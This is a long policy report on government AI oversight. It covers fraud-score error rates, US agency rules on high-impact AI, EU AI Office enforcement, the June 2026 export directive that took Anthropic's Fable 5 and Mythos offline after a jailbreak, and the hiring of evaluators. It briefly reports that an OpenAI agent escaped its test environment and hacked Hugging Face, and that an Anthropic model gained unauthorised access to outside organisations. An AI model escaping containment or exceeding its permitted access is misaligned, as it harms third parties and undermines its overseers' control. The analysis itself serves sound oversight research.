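The low figure comes mainly from the rarity of fraud. The same system would be right in 49 percent of its flags if 5 percent of claims were fraudulent, but in only 8 percent if half a percent were. An agency therefore cannot rely on results from another programme with a different fraud rate, and it needs a fair estimate of its own rate to judge how likely a flagged claim is to be fraudulent.

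The score is still useful for deciding which claims to investigate first, because a flagged claim is about 15 times as likely to be fraudulent as one picked at random. But it is far too inaccurate to justify stopping payments, since 5.5 honest people would lose their money for each fraudster caught.

Even after human review, most of the people penalised could be innocent. Suppose that, among the claimants the score flagged, reviewers clear 80 percent of the honest ones and confirm 90 percent of the fraudsters. They would correctly confirm 810 fraudsters but wrongly confirm 990 honest claimants. For 95 percent of the confirmed cases to be real fraud, the reviewers would have to clear all but about 40 of the 4,950 honest claimants. They could do that only by examining the evidence in each file, and automation bias would make it harder.

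The 5 percent is also an average. If a tenth of honest claimants were in a minority group that the system wrongly flagged 14 percent of the time, and it wrongly flagged everyone else 4 percent of the time, the overall rate would still be 5 percent.

The drafting assistant does not appear in Vought's categories and would not normally be the basis for a decision. It can still do harm, for instance by giving a claimant the wrong deadline for an appeal, but a caseworker who reads the letter can catch that, and the agency can take the deadline from a fixed template. These safeguards would suit the two tools:

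| | Drafting assistant | Fraud score |
|---|---|---|
| Class under M-25-21 | Probably not high-impact | Presumed high-impact |
| Test before use | Caseworkers check a few dozen letters | Statistician runs it on past claims with known outcomes and reports errors by group |
| Human check | Caseworker reads each letter | Trained investigator examines the evidence before any payment stops |
| Monitoring | Regular sample of letters | Share of flags that prove wrong, by group, and a random sample of unflagged claims |
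| Remedy | Corrected letter | Notice that a score prompted the review, and an appeal to a person |
| Reason to stop | Repeated errors on dates or sums | Wrong flags above a limit set in advance, or no staff to review them |

Testing the fraud score requires large samples. A random sample of 1,000 past claims would contain about ten fraudulent ones, too few to show that the score detects 90 percent of fraud. Only about one in 940 unflagged claims is fraudulent, so a sample used to check for missed fraud must also be large.

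The assistant's class depends on what staff do with it. If caseworkers began asking it to summarise claimants' files and recommend an outcome, the agency would have to classify it again. Similarly, the fraud score's safeguards depend on what happens after a flag. Langevin describes REACH VET, a Department of Veterans Affairs programme that predicts which veterans are at high risk of suicide so that clinicians can contact them. A false flag there would usually lead to an unnecessary offer of help, but a missed case could end in a death. Even if REACH VET had the same error rates as the fraud score, the department would be right to tolerate many more false flags and to concentrate its monitoring on the veterans the system misses.

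### What counts as a principal basis

Most of the dispute over the American rules concerns the words "a principal basis". Kupor, who heads OPM, argues that AI output is generally not a principal basis for a decision when an official independently reviews the underlying record, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result, because the official's own review justifies the decision. On this view, an agency could let AI screen résumés, or even rank candidates, without following the minimum practices.

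Under Kupor's strict conditions, a use is high-impact if officials in practice merely ratify what the AI produces, regardless of the written procedure, or if an official's recorded reasons for rejecting someone only restate the AI's. But an agency writes its determination when it plans the system, and it learns only later whether reviewers do more than click "approve". It could check by counting how often reviewers depart from the AI's recommendation and by giving them some files with planted errors.

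In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed the clearer instructions but objected that a tool can strongly affect an outcome and still escape the safeguards. In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, said it "can be really hard to tell" whether a system is a principal basis for a decision. She thought it would be much easier to ask whether the system is part of the decision-making process at all. Her test would be clearer, but it would also require heavy review of many harmless tools, such as a spelling checker that a caseworker runs on her decision letters.

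The fraud score exposes a different weakness in OPM's argument. The agency first decides whether to investigate a flagged claimant, and may later decide to stop her payments. An investigator's independent review can justify stopping the payments, but the agency chooses whom to investigate before that review, based on the score alone. If the agency withholds money during the investigation, that choice itself has a significant effect, so the score is high-impact however careful the investigator is.

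### The Chief AI Officer

At the largest agencies, the Chief AI Officer must hold a senior executive post or its equivalent. She is vice-chair of a governance board under the deputy secretary and maintains the agency's inventory of AI uses, which has a public version. Vought gives her no express power to switch a system off. The agency has the duty to discontinue a non-compliant system, and he wants the officials who run each programme to accept its risks. But if she reclassifies a use as high-impact and refuses a waiver, the agency must follow the minimum practices or stop the use. That formal authority will achieve little if the deputy secretary sides with the programme.

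An agency may appoint its chief information, data or technology officer as Chief AI Officer, provided that person has significant expertise in AI. According to Langevin, some Chief AI Officers are career officials with technical staff of their own, while others are acting or combine the post with unrelated work and have little support. A chief information officer has the advantage of a budget and already knows which systems the agency runs. The main drawback is that she has less attention to give to AI. A waiver requires a risk assessment of a particular system, and an officer who also handles network failures may simply sign what the programme office drafts.

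Even a full-time officer has a conflict of interest. Her role under the memorandum is to "champion" the agency's AI goals and promote adoption, but she is also in charge of exemptions from the safeguards. A waiver immediately helps her meet the adoption goal, and nobody may ever connect any resulting harm with her decision. Combining the roles has some merit, because programme managers may be more open about a troubled tool with someone who wants it to succeed, and people lose out when agencies fail to use good tools. But the check on her is weak, because the independent reviewer of an impact assessment may come from her own office. The memorandum excludes only people who worked on the system's development.

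Requiring a lawyer or privacy official to sign waivers as well would be a simple remedy. The General Services Administration, which manages shared technology and purchasing for the government, partly does this. It sends waiver requests to both its Chief AI Officer and a senior board, but the officer co-chairs that board.

### Authority for the person who reviews

Article 26(2) of the EU's AI Act requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A caseworker who could write a note of disagreement but not release a payment would lack the authority it requires. M-25-21 also calls for training and suitable oversight, but it explicitly requires "necessary authority" only for the Chief AI Officer.

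Supporting reviewers includes giving them enough time for each case. If one full-time reviewer working 1,700 hours a year handled all 5,850 flags, she would have about 17 minutes for each. That might be enough to confirm that a document is missing, but rarely enough to establish whether two people live together. An agency that cannot afford more reviewers should raise the threshold for a flag and accept that it will miss more fraud.

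European claimants won't have this protection until 2 December 2027. The duties for high-risk uses, such as deciding on public benefits, were due to begin in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed them. For AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, they begin on 2 August 2028. Data protection law provides some protection in the meantime. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. That test depends on the score's influence, so it is closer to Friedler's approach than to OPM's.

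### Judgement against fixed rules

Much of the American procedure relies on officials' judgement, and some critics would prefer fixed rules. The most useful experiment on this choice comes from pollution control. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with the environmental regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat and 960 industrial plants. They randomly chose about half the plants for extra inspections, roughly doubling how often inspectors visited them. The regulator had to assign the extra visits at random, so inspectors could not direct them to the plants they knew were dirtiest. The regulator continued to inspect the other plants at its own discretion.

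Doubling the number of inspections improved compliance only slightly. The random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits the regulator chose. Duflo and colleagues then used the results to estimate a model of how the regulator targets plants. When the regulator could choose, it inspected half the plants less than once a year and might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times a year. They estimated that inspections targeted this way reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections would have.

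The threefold difference comes from the model, so it is less certain than the experiment's direct results. The regulator's information about the plants was also poor, and the researchers estimated that better monitoring would reduce emissions further. Above all, the inspectors could choose which plants to examine, but the legal limits on emissions were the same for every plant. The study therefore supports letting a Chief AI Officer choose which systems to examine most closely, but not which systems have to meet the minimum practices.

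Discretion also allows favouritism and inconsistency. Brookings found inconsistency within the Department of Homeland Security, where Immigration and Customs Enforcement marked uses as not high-impact when the output was not the principal basis for a decision, while Customs and Border Protection marked such uses as high-impact. Departments also vary widely in how often they apply the label. According to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’*, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) gave it to two of its nearly 450 uses. The share was 23 percent at Homeland Security, 36 percent at Justice and 59 percent at Veterans Affairs. Differences in the departments' work explain some of this variation, but it is odd for a health department to come last when the definition of high-impact names human health.

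Favouritism is harder to detect. An official could approve a tool because a well-connected vendor sells it or her superior wants it, and the paperwork would look the same as if she had judged it honestly.

Defenders of discretion can reply that officials must give written reasons, agencies must publish their waivers and people can appeal. These are good safeguards in principle, but the published reasons are too short for outsiders to check the decisions. One HHS system extracts details about parents from government notices on children separated from them at the border. Another extracts information from reports about the safety of children released from the department's care. In 2024 the department classed the first system as safety-impacting, along with an earlier tool very similar to the second. In 2025 it ruled that neither system was high-impact, and Anex-Ries complained to FedScoop that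 its justifications were two sentences long. The department may well be right, since extracting names from a form is a modest task and the old records were unreliable. But the 2024 version of the second tool also recommended which reports to deal with first, and an outsider cannot tell from the new entry whether any tool still does this. *AI Use by the US Government* (2026) similarly criticizes the whole inventory, where descriptions are typically one sentence long.

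Appeals do not fill this gap. A claimant can challenge the decision in her own case, but not the agency's choice to class the system as low-risk, and the memorandum gives the public no enforceable rights. Central checks would be more promising. By FedScoop's count, agencies across the government had listed 110 uses that were presumed high-impact but determined not to be. OMB can demand the paperwork behind these determinations, and a small team could read all of it.

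### The record on compliance

American agencies have a history of falling short on AI rules. Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, examined how the federal government carried out two executive orders and a law on AI, all from Donald Trump's first term. From public information, they could verify that it had met fewer than 40 percent of 45 legal requirements. Nearly half of the agencies had not published an inventory of their AI uses, including some that demonstrably used machine learning. This count leaves out steps that agencies took without announcing them, so the true record may have been somewhat better.

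Inventories have since become more common, with almost twice as many agencies in the consolidated federal list for 2025 as in the 2023 list. Agencies also have more AI to oversee. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) found that reported AI uses at 11 agencies nearly doubled, from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, and that generative AI uses rose from 32 to 282.

Reporting on safeguards has not kept pace with agencies' use of AI. In the 2025 inventories, Brookings counted 445 high-impact uses, about 12 percent of the total. More than 85 percent of the deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information. When a field is blank, the safeguard may still exist, but nobody outside the agency can check. Brookings also matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 lists. Agencies had kept 175 in the class with stricter requirements and moved 32 out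 of it, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. In more than half of the 32 cases, they argued that the system was not a principal basis for a decision.

Those figures mostly describe the position before the April 2026 deadline. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* asked 28 agencies what they had done by then, and the answers varied widely. Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses and had withdrawn or retired four others. The State Department listed no appeal process for either of its two remaining high-impact uses. NASA said its only high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed the independent review was incomplete. Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce and Transportation had posted no update, although Homeland Security was using Mobile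 Fortify, an app that lets agents identify people from a photograph.

Some agencies met the deadline by reclassifying systems as not high-impact. The Energy Department did this with two Microsoft Copilot products, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it with a records management system. These changes could be evasion, but they could also be corrections, because a cautious agency might wrongly class general office tools and record-keeping as high-impact at first. Waivers were very rare. One of the few that FedScoop found was for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which the Energy Department had classed as not high-impact, so it should not have needed a waiver. Waivers could be rare because agencies follow the practices, or because reclassifying a system is easier than asking for an exemption.

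Even agencies that want to comply may lack the staff. GAO found that the office overseeing the military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). The US tax agency has lost AI staff. At the Agriculture Department, IT programme manager Rudolf Rojas said cuts to staff and contract support had made it "untenable" to keep a person in the loop (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He would instead give AI agents minimal privileges, monitor them continuously and let them report back.

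This may be proportionate for software that watches a computer network. Tight limits on what an agent can do prevent much of the harm, and requiring a person to approve every step might add little besides delay. Continuous monitoring of the fraud score could show that 85 percent of its flags were wrong, but somebody would still have to open the 5,850 files to find out which ones.

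## Who has the power to act against an AI developer

A benefits agency can stop using a bad fraud-scoring system, but a government worried about a frontier model that anyone can use has to get the developer to act. To do that, an official needs legal power over the company, or enough influence that the company prefers to cooperate.

### From a question to a fine

In rising order, officials may be able to ask a developer for information, compel it to answer, test its model, advise on what the test found, delay a release, order changes, withdraw the model from the market, and fine the company. The main bodies have very different shares of these powers:

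| Power | CAISSI and UK AISI | EU AI Office | US Bureau of Industry and Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for information | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Compel information | No | Yes (Article 91) | Yes, about exports |
| Test a model | If the developer agrees | Yes (Article 92) | No |
| Advise | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Delay a release | No | No approval stage before release | By requiring an export licence |
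| Order changes | No | Yes (Article 93) | Only as a condition of a licence |
| Withdraw a model | No | Yes (Article 93) | In effect, by barring foreign access |
| Fine | No | Yes (Article 101) | Yes, for breaking export rules |

The order is only rough. A fine hurts the company but leaves the model in use, so regulators mostly use fines to back up their other powers. Withdrawal works for a model the developer runs on its own computers. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), copies will stay on other people's machines whatever the regulator orders.

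US agencies lack intermediate powers over AI developers. The export bureau can cut off a model's foreign users, but it cannot order a developer to repair a fault. An office whose only strong power is drastic tends to do either nothing or too much. Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill in September that would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*. At the maximum penalty, a violation lasting a year would cost about $91 million, a modest sum for the largest developers.

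Existing American law offers few other powers to act against an AI developer. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) found no statute that clearly lets the president force developers to submit models for vetting. The most likely candidate was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on wartime supply that Joe Biden used in 2023 to require reports on AI tests. It lets officials gather information from industry, but mainly to find weak points in supply chains. Ball and Frazier instead proposed a voluntary test two or three weeks before release. If CAISSI found a serious danger, it would tell the government's cybersecurity agency, which could pay to protect hospitals, local governments and other likely victims. That agency already has the power to help defenders, so the plan could do some good even if the developer changed nothing.

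### Formal and real authority

The table shows who has the legal right to decide. Aghion and Tirole (1997) called this formal authority in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* and distinguished it from real authority, effective control over the decision. Real authority often belongs to the person whose advice the formal decision-maker follows.

In their model, a superior and an adviser each try to find out which of several actions is best. Some of the actions would be disastrous, so anyone who has learned nothing prefers to leave things as they are. The superior learns which action is best with probability *E*, in which case she decides for herself. The adviser learns this with probability *e*. If only the adviser is informed, the superior follows the advice, so the adviser in effect decides with probability (1 − *E*)*e*.

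Suppose a busy minister knows enough to decide in 10 percent of cases (*E* = 0.1), and a good testing unit does in 80 percent (*e* = 0.8). The minister decides her 10 percent herself. The unit decides when it knows enough and she doesn't, which is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 percent of cases. In the remaining 18 percent, neither knows enough and nothing happens.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, both people also choose how hard to work at becoming informed. The adviser's knowledge matters only when the superior has none, so the adviser has less reason to work as *E* rises. Suppose the work needed to reach a given *e* grows with the square of *e*. If the minister took more interest and raised *E* to 0.5, the unit's *e* would fall from 0.8 to about 0.44, and the chance that nobody was informed would rise from 18 to 28 percent. The real effect may be smaller, since many scientists would presumably test just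 as hard whether or not a minister was reading up on the subject. Ministers still have a reason to be cautious about doing their testers' work themselves.

The 72 percent figure assumes that the superior listens to the unit. If she ignored half of its informed advice, its share would fall to 36 percent. She might do so because she has other aims, such as getting American models to market before Chinese ones. A superior who is confident but wrong also reduces the unit's share, because she acts as if she were informed and never asks for advice. The formula also applies to any other adviser. When a minister knows little, real authority passes to whoever gives her a convincing account, which may be a company with its own interests.

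UK AISI's work can be influential. Ball and Frazier cite its finding that Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking skills, could carry out with some reliability a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take people 20 hours. But if a developer refuses to share a model with the institute, no minister has a general power to require it. The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but by December 2026 the government had not introduced a bill. Other British regulators, including the data protection authority and the communications regulator Ofcom, have strong powers, but only over matters such as personal data and illegal online content.

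### What Brussels has done with its powers

The AI Act formally gives its enforcement powers over general-purpose models to the European Commission, which entrusts the work to the AI Office. The strongest powers are conditional. For example, under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to reduce a systemic risk (roughly, a risk of large-scale harm across the EU) only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern".

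Article 101 allows a fine only if the developer acted intentionally or negligently. The Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Article 101 sets the same maximum, 3 percent of turnover, for withholding information or access to a model as for breaking the substantive rules, though Christoph gives a maximum of 1 percent for withholding. For a company of Alphabet's size, 3 percent would exceed €9 billion.

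The office began with the mildest of these powers, the formal request for information. It sent the first requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after the powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The letters were titled "Simple request for information", but an incomplete or misleading answer can lead to a fine. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes questions about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Mills reports more than 30 recipients but dates the letters to 1 September. The August date is probably right, because Mätzler's firm represents developers before the office.

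Two incidents from the summer have become the EU AI Office's first hard case. An OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the office found the documents volunteered by the two companies insufficient and sent them requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, disclosed this in October.

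Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents at all. Article 2(8) exempts testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. But Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its sale or use. The office may therefore have a stronger case if the model involved was already on sale in Europe.

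The Commission has mentioned its stronger powers but has not used them. On 11 September, a spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). On 5 December, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings might open that month or in January. That would be about five months after the OpenAI incident, and a fine would come much later. Under a similar law for large online platforms, the Commission opened a case against X in December 2023 and fined it two years later.

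Some of this slowness comes from procedures that protect companies. Some may come from a shortage of staff. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that fewer than a third of the office worked on AI safety shortly before the powers took effect. Politics may also contribute, because the commissioners above the office's experts hold the formal authority and have other concerns. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that Brussels hopes to reach a global AI deal after the American midterm elections, which could be one of those concerns.

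### June 2026 in Washington

On 2 June, US President Donald Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI that directs agencies to design a voluntary framework. Under this framework, developers could give the government access to a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes that a May draft had allowed 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14. The signed order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licensing or clearance of new models.

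A week later, Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards meant to stop people using it for cyberattacks. Until then, Anthropic had shared Mythos only with selected organisations, so they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software. Anthropic had told the government about the Fable release several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

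Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials sent him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because AI-powered attacks threatened banks.

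On Friday 12 June, officials told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or remove the models. Anthropic says they gave it 90 minutes. Soon after 5 p.m., it received a letter signed by the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. This included foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at short notice, so it had switched off both models for everyone by 10 p.m.

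Access returned in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but his letter did not mention Fable 5. Both models were available again on 1 July.

Also on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the company said this kind of process should not become the "long-term default". No export directive compelled OpenAI to hold back, but one had just taken Anthropic's models offline. On 8 July, the administration gave OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, according to an Axios report that the Center for American Progress cites. The following week, a White House official told CNBC that the administration does not approve releases. The article, reposted as *The Trump administration is now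 dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), also reported that officials had begun to decide which organisations got early access to new models, which developers had previously decided themselves.

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finalised the voluntary framework, but did not disclose the document or the test measures (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models it covered.

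### Who assessed the risk

The known assessment behind the June directive began with Amazon, a private company that had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. Amazon therefore had something to lose by raising the alarm, but it also had commercial interests that a government tester would not have. *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that Amazon's findings were "run past" the National Security Agency, and that Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, felt they had "proof". This review took less than a day. The agency was also not neutral. The Washington Post reported that it had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. CAISSI's part is unclear. Kessler pointed to it at the budget hearing, but no CAISSI assessment has been published.

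Lutnick held the formal authority because his department administers export controls. Bessent and the White House officials around him seem to have held the real authority, and they based their judgement largely on a report from outside government. In the terms of Aghion and Tirole's model, they were superiors who knew little themselves and followed the adviser who happened to reach them.

The government did not publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out. Outsiders learned of its contents from Anthropic and from reporters who obtained the letter. Letters of this type are normally private. The department often uses them to tell a chip company that it needs a licence for a particular Chinese customer, but it had never used one to cut off foreigners everywhere.

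Publishing more would have helped settle a factual dispute. Anthropic said that the jailbreak was relatively simple and that other available models could do the same things. Officials said that it unlocked dangerous abilities. Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the researchers had found weaknesses by asking what any defender would ask. Anthropic had given her the report, so she was not neutral either. Testers could probably have compared several models' answers to the same requests within days, but no such comparison has been made public.

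### The case for the directive and the case against

The administration's best argument is that it acted quickly, getting the models offline about a day after Amazon's warning. If Fable's safeguards had failed, every hour the models stayed online would have given attackers access to a tool that Anthropic had called too dangerous for general release. The European AI Office could hardly have acted that fast, because it would have needed an evaluation before ordering a developer to reduce the risk.

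Officials also had national security reasons. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports worries that China could gain access to the model or copy it through distillation, training another model on its outputs. One official told Axios that other companies' models were not at Mythos's level, which would explain why the letter went only to Anthropic. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that officials described the controls as a last resort after hours of asking the company to cooperate. But a source at Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the ultimatum came without any earlier sign that the government saw a threat.

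The legal objections are serious. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter: a power in a 2018 law to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule about items that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The firm, which advises companies on export law, found a factual basis for the worry about foreign intelligence services, but no precedent for using that worry to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

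Another difficulty is that users of Fable never received the model itself, but sent it questions over the internet. The department had said in three advisory opinions (2009, 2011 and 2014) that using software remotely in this way is not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that at least some legislators thought it had none. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because American courts have treated published computer code as protected speech.

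Critics also thought that the wrong agency had acted. Export law governs who receives a product and where, while the complaint about Fable was that its safeguards did not work, which is just as much of a problem if the attacker is American. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it followed no formal test or agreed threshold. It added that the government's earlier quarrel with Anthropic over military uses of the company's models made the motive hard to judge. The Center for American Progress, a think tank aligned with the Democrats, accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It worries most that secret criteria would let a president favour allies, for example by giving one political party early access to a powerful model before an election.

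That worry is hypothetical, but others also object to a voluntary scheme backed by an unspoken threat. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued on 26 June that the executive order had created an involuntary approval system in practice. Just Security pointed out that a mandatory system would need a statute, and that the order invoked none. A developer that complies with an informal request has no formal order to challenge, so courts may never properly test whether the arrangement is legal.

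The government could still have sent the letter on the Friday night and then published its reasons a week or two later, leaving out the details of the jailbreak. For future cases, Mayer Brown suggests a more regular process, in which the department could identify the technical features that concern it and publish a control on any model that has them, using a category that export law already reserves for new technologies.

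### Giving authority to the people who know

An obvious remedy is to let the people with the knowledge decide. *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (Bandiera, Best and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 600 procurement officers in 26 districts of Punjab, Pakistan. The officers bought routine goods, such as paper and pens, for government offices. Monitors had to approve their spending and could delay it by asking for more documents.

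The researchers randomly divided the officers into four groups. They gave one group more autonomy, partly by fixing the list of documents that monitors could demand. A second group could earn bonuses for getting good value, a third got both, and the fourth saw no change. Autonomy alone cut the prices officers paid by 9 percent without lowering quality. The gain was larger where the monitor tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial year. Bonuses did little on average, but they worked where the monitor did not cause delays.

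So it is best to take authority away from whoever is misusing it, which in Punjab was often the monitor. If the officers had been more corrupt and the monitors more diligent, the same reform might have raised prices. The stakes also differ, because one bad purchase of pens wastes little money, while a testing unit that wrongly withdraws a model used by hundreds of millions of people does enormous harm. The experiment therefore gives some support to letting testers use powers with small, reversible effects on their own, such as demanding documents or ordering a delay of a few days, but much less to letting them withdraw models.

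An agency that has both knowledge and authority may still act too late. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, examines banks and can order them to change. Its 2023 *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* explains how it failed to do so in time. Silicon Valley Bank's assets roughly tripled between 2019 and 2021. In 2020, 2021 and 2022, supervisors noticed weaknesses in how the bank managed the risk of rising interest rates, but they did not issue a formal finding about them until November 2022. They also spent more than seven months preparing an agreement that would have committed the bank to wider repairs, and had not delivered it when the bank collapsed in March 2023. At that point the bank had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks.

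The Federal Reserve supervisors who oversaw Silicon Valley Bank had far more legal power than CAISI has. They did not fully grasp how vulnerable the bank was, and they hesitated to act on the problems they did see. Staff told the Fed's review that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before reaching a conclusion. Michael Barr, who led the review, blamed this partly on policies from before he took charge of supervision, a conclusion he had an interest in reaching. Even so, the timeline shows that the supervisors acted too slowly. An AI regulator could fail in the same way, by sending repeated letters about a fault that its staff know is serious.

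### Three ways to connect testers and deciders

The Fable dispute is a useful test for different arrangements because much of it depended on whether the jailbreak gave attackers anything they could not already get from other models.

Under the European design, the same body runs the tests and decides whether to act. Its staff could run the comparison themselves and would know from the start what evidence an order requires. The main dangers are delay, as with Silicon Valley Bank, and a reluctance to admit that an earlier test was wrong. Deadlines would help with the delay, for example by requiring the office to either act or close the file within 60 days of a serious finding. Courts and outside experts, such as those on the EU's scientific panel, can correct some mistakes.

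A government can also keep the body that tests AI separate from the one that decides what to do, but require the second to respond to the first's findings. The United States does this for transport safety. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and recommends changes but cannot order them. The Secretary of Transportation must reply within 90 days to each recommendation addressed to the department, and must give reasons for refusing any. For AI, CAISSI would send its finding to the Commerce Secretary, who would have to respond in writing, within days if the danger was urgent.

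This would suit the United States fairly well, because it needs no new regulator and leaves CAISSI's relations with developers largely intact. Companies might share less with a unit whose findings could trigger an order, although they already know that the government can act without such findings. The arrangement depends on the findings being public. The transport board's recommendations are influential because anyone can read them, and a secretary who ignores one will have to explain why after the next crash. If CAISSI's findings stayed secret, the secretary could reject them without having to explain the decision publicly. The arrangement would also leave the gap in American powers, since an official who can only restrict exports can do little with a good finding about faulty safeguards.

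In the remaining design, which was used in June 2026, politicians decide with advice from experts. There is a good argument for this, because shutting down a product with hundreds of millions of users affects the economy and relations with allies, and voters can remove a president more easily than a laboratory scientist. But the advice must come from someone competent, and in June nothing required the politicians to ask the government's own testers before acting on a company's report.

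Congress could fix this and still let the executive act quickly. The Center for American Progress wants a law that lets the executive restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Such a law could also make the restriction lapse unless CAISSI delivered a written assessment. Under a 14-day limit, the administration could still have acted on the night of 12 June, but it would have had to show by 26 June how Fable compared with other models.

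## How merit hiring works and why it is slow for AI specialists

A testing unit that has 14 days to assess a model must already employ the people who will assess it, because governments take months to hire. They fill most such posts through merit hiring, in which civil servants are selected by open competition on ability, under rules that limit favouritism. In the United States, filling a federal job took an average of 101 days in the 2024 fiscal year, according to OPM's *FY 2026-2027 Agency Priority Goals*, which set a target of 80 days. OPM later gave an average of 87 days when it promoted AI in recruitment, which suggests some progress.

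### What the rules prevent

For much of the nineteenth century, Americans got federal jobs mainly through party or personal connections, an arrangement known as the spoils system. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Hiring Process for Positions in the Competitive Civil Service* (2025) describes how the Pendleton Act of 1883 replaced it with open competition. The jobs subject to this competition make up the competitive service, which had about 1.2 million employees in September 2024, a majority of the federal workforce. Agencies fill excepted service jobs under different rules.

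Without such rules, a minister could put a party donor's son in charge of testing AI models, or a friend of the company whose model is being tested. Public notice and written criteria make it harder to reject applicants because of their race or sex, since they can compare the reasons they receive with the criteria. Merit rules also protect against political loyalty tests. An evaluator who got her job by professing loyalty to a president would find it hard to report that a model he had praised was dangerous.

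Much of the delay comes from these protections, because officials have to document each step so that an auditor or a rejected applicant can check it.

### An evaluator applies for a federal job

Before an agency can advertise a competitive-service job testing language models, it has to analyse the job, listing its tasks and the skills they require. It also assigns the job to an occupational series and a grade, which determine the minimum qualifications and the pay. New occupations fit this system badly. Agencies advertised for data scientists under the IT specialist series in one round of hiring and under the management analyst series in another.

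The agency then posts the vacancy on USAJOBS, the government's jobs website, in a notice that must include 18 pieces of information. When applications close, human resources staff check which applicants are eligible, which usually means being an adult American citizen, and then which are qualified. Few of these staff know AI, so they may be unable to tell an applicant who has designed AI evaluations from one who has only read about them.

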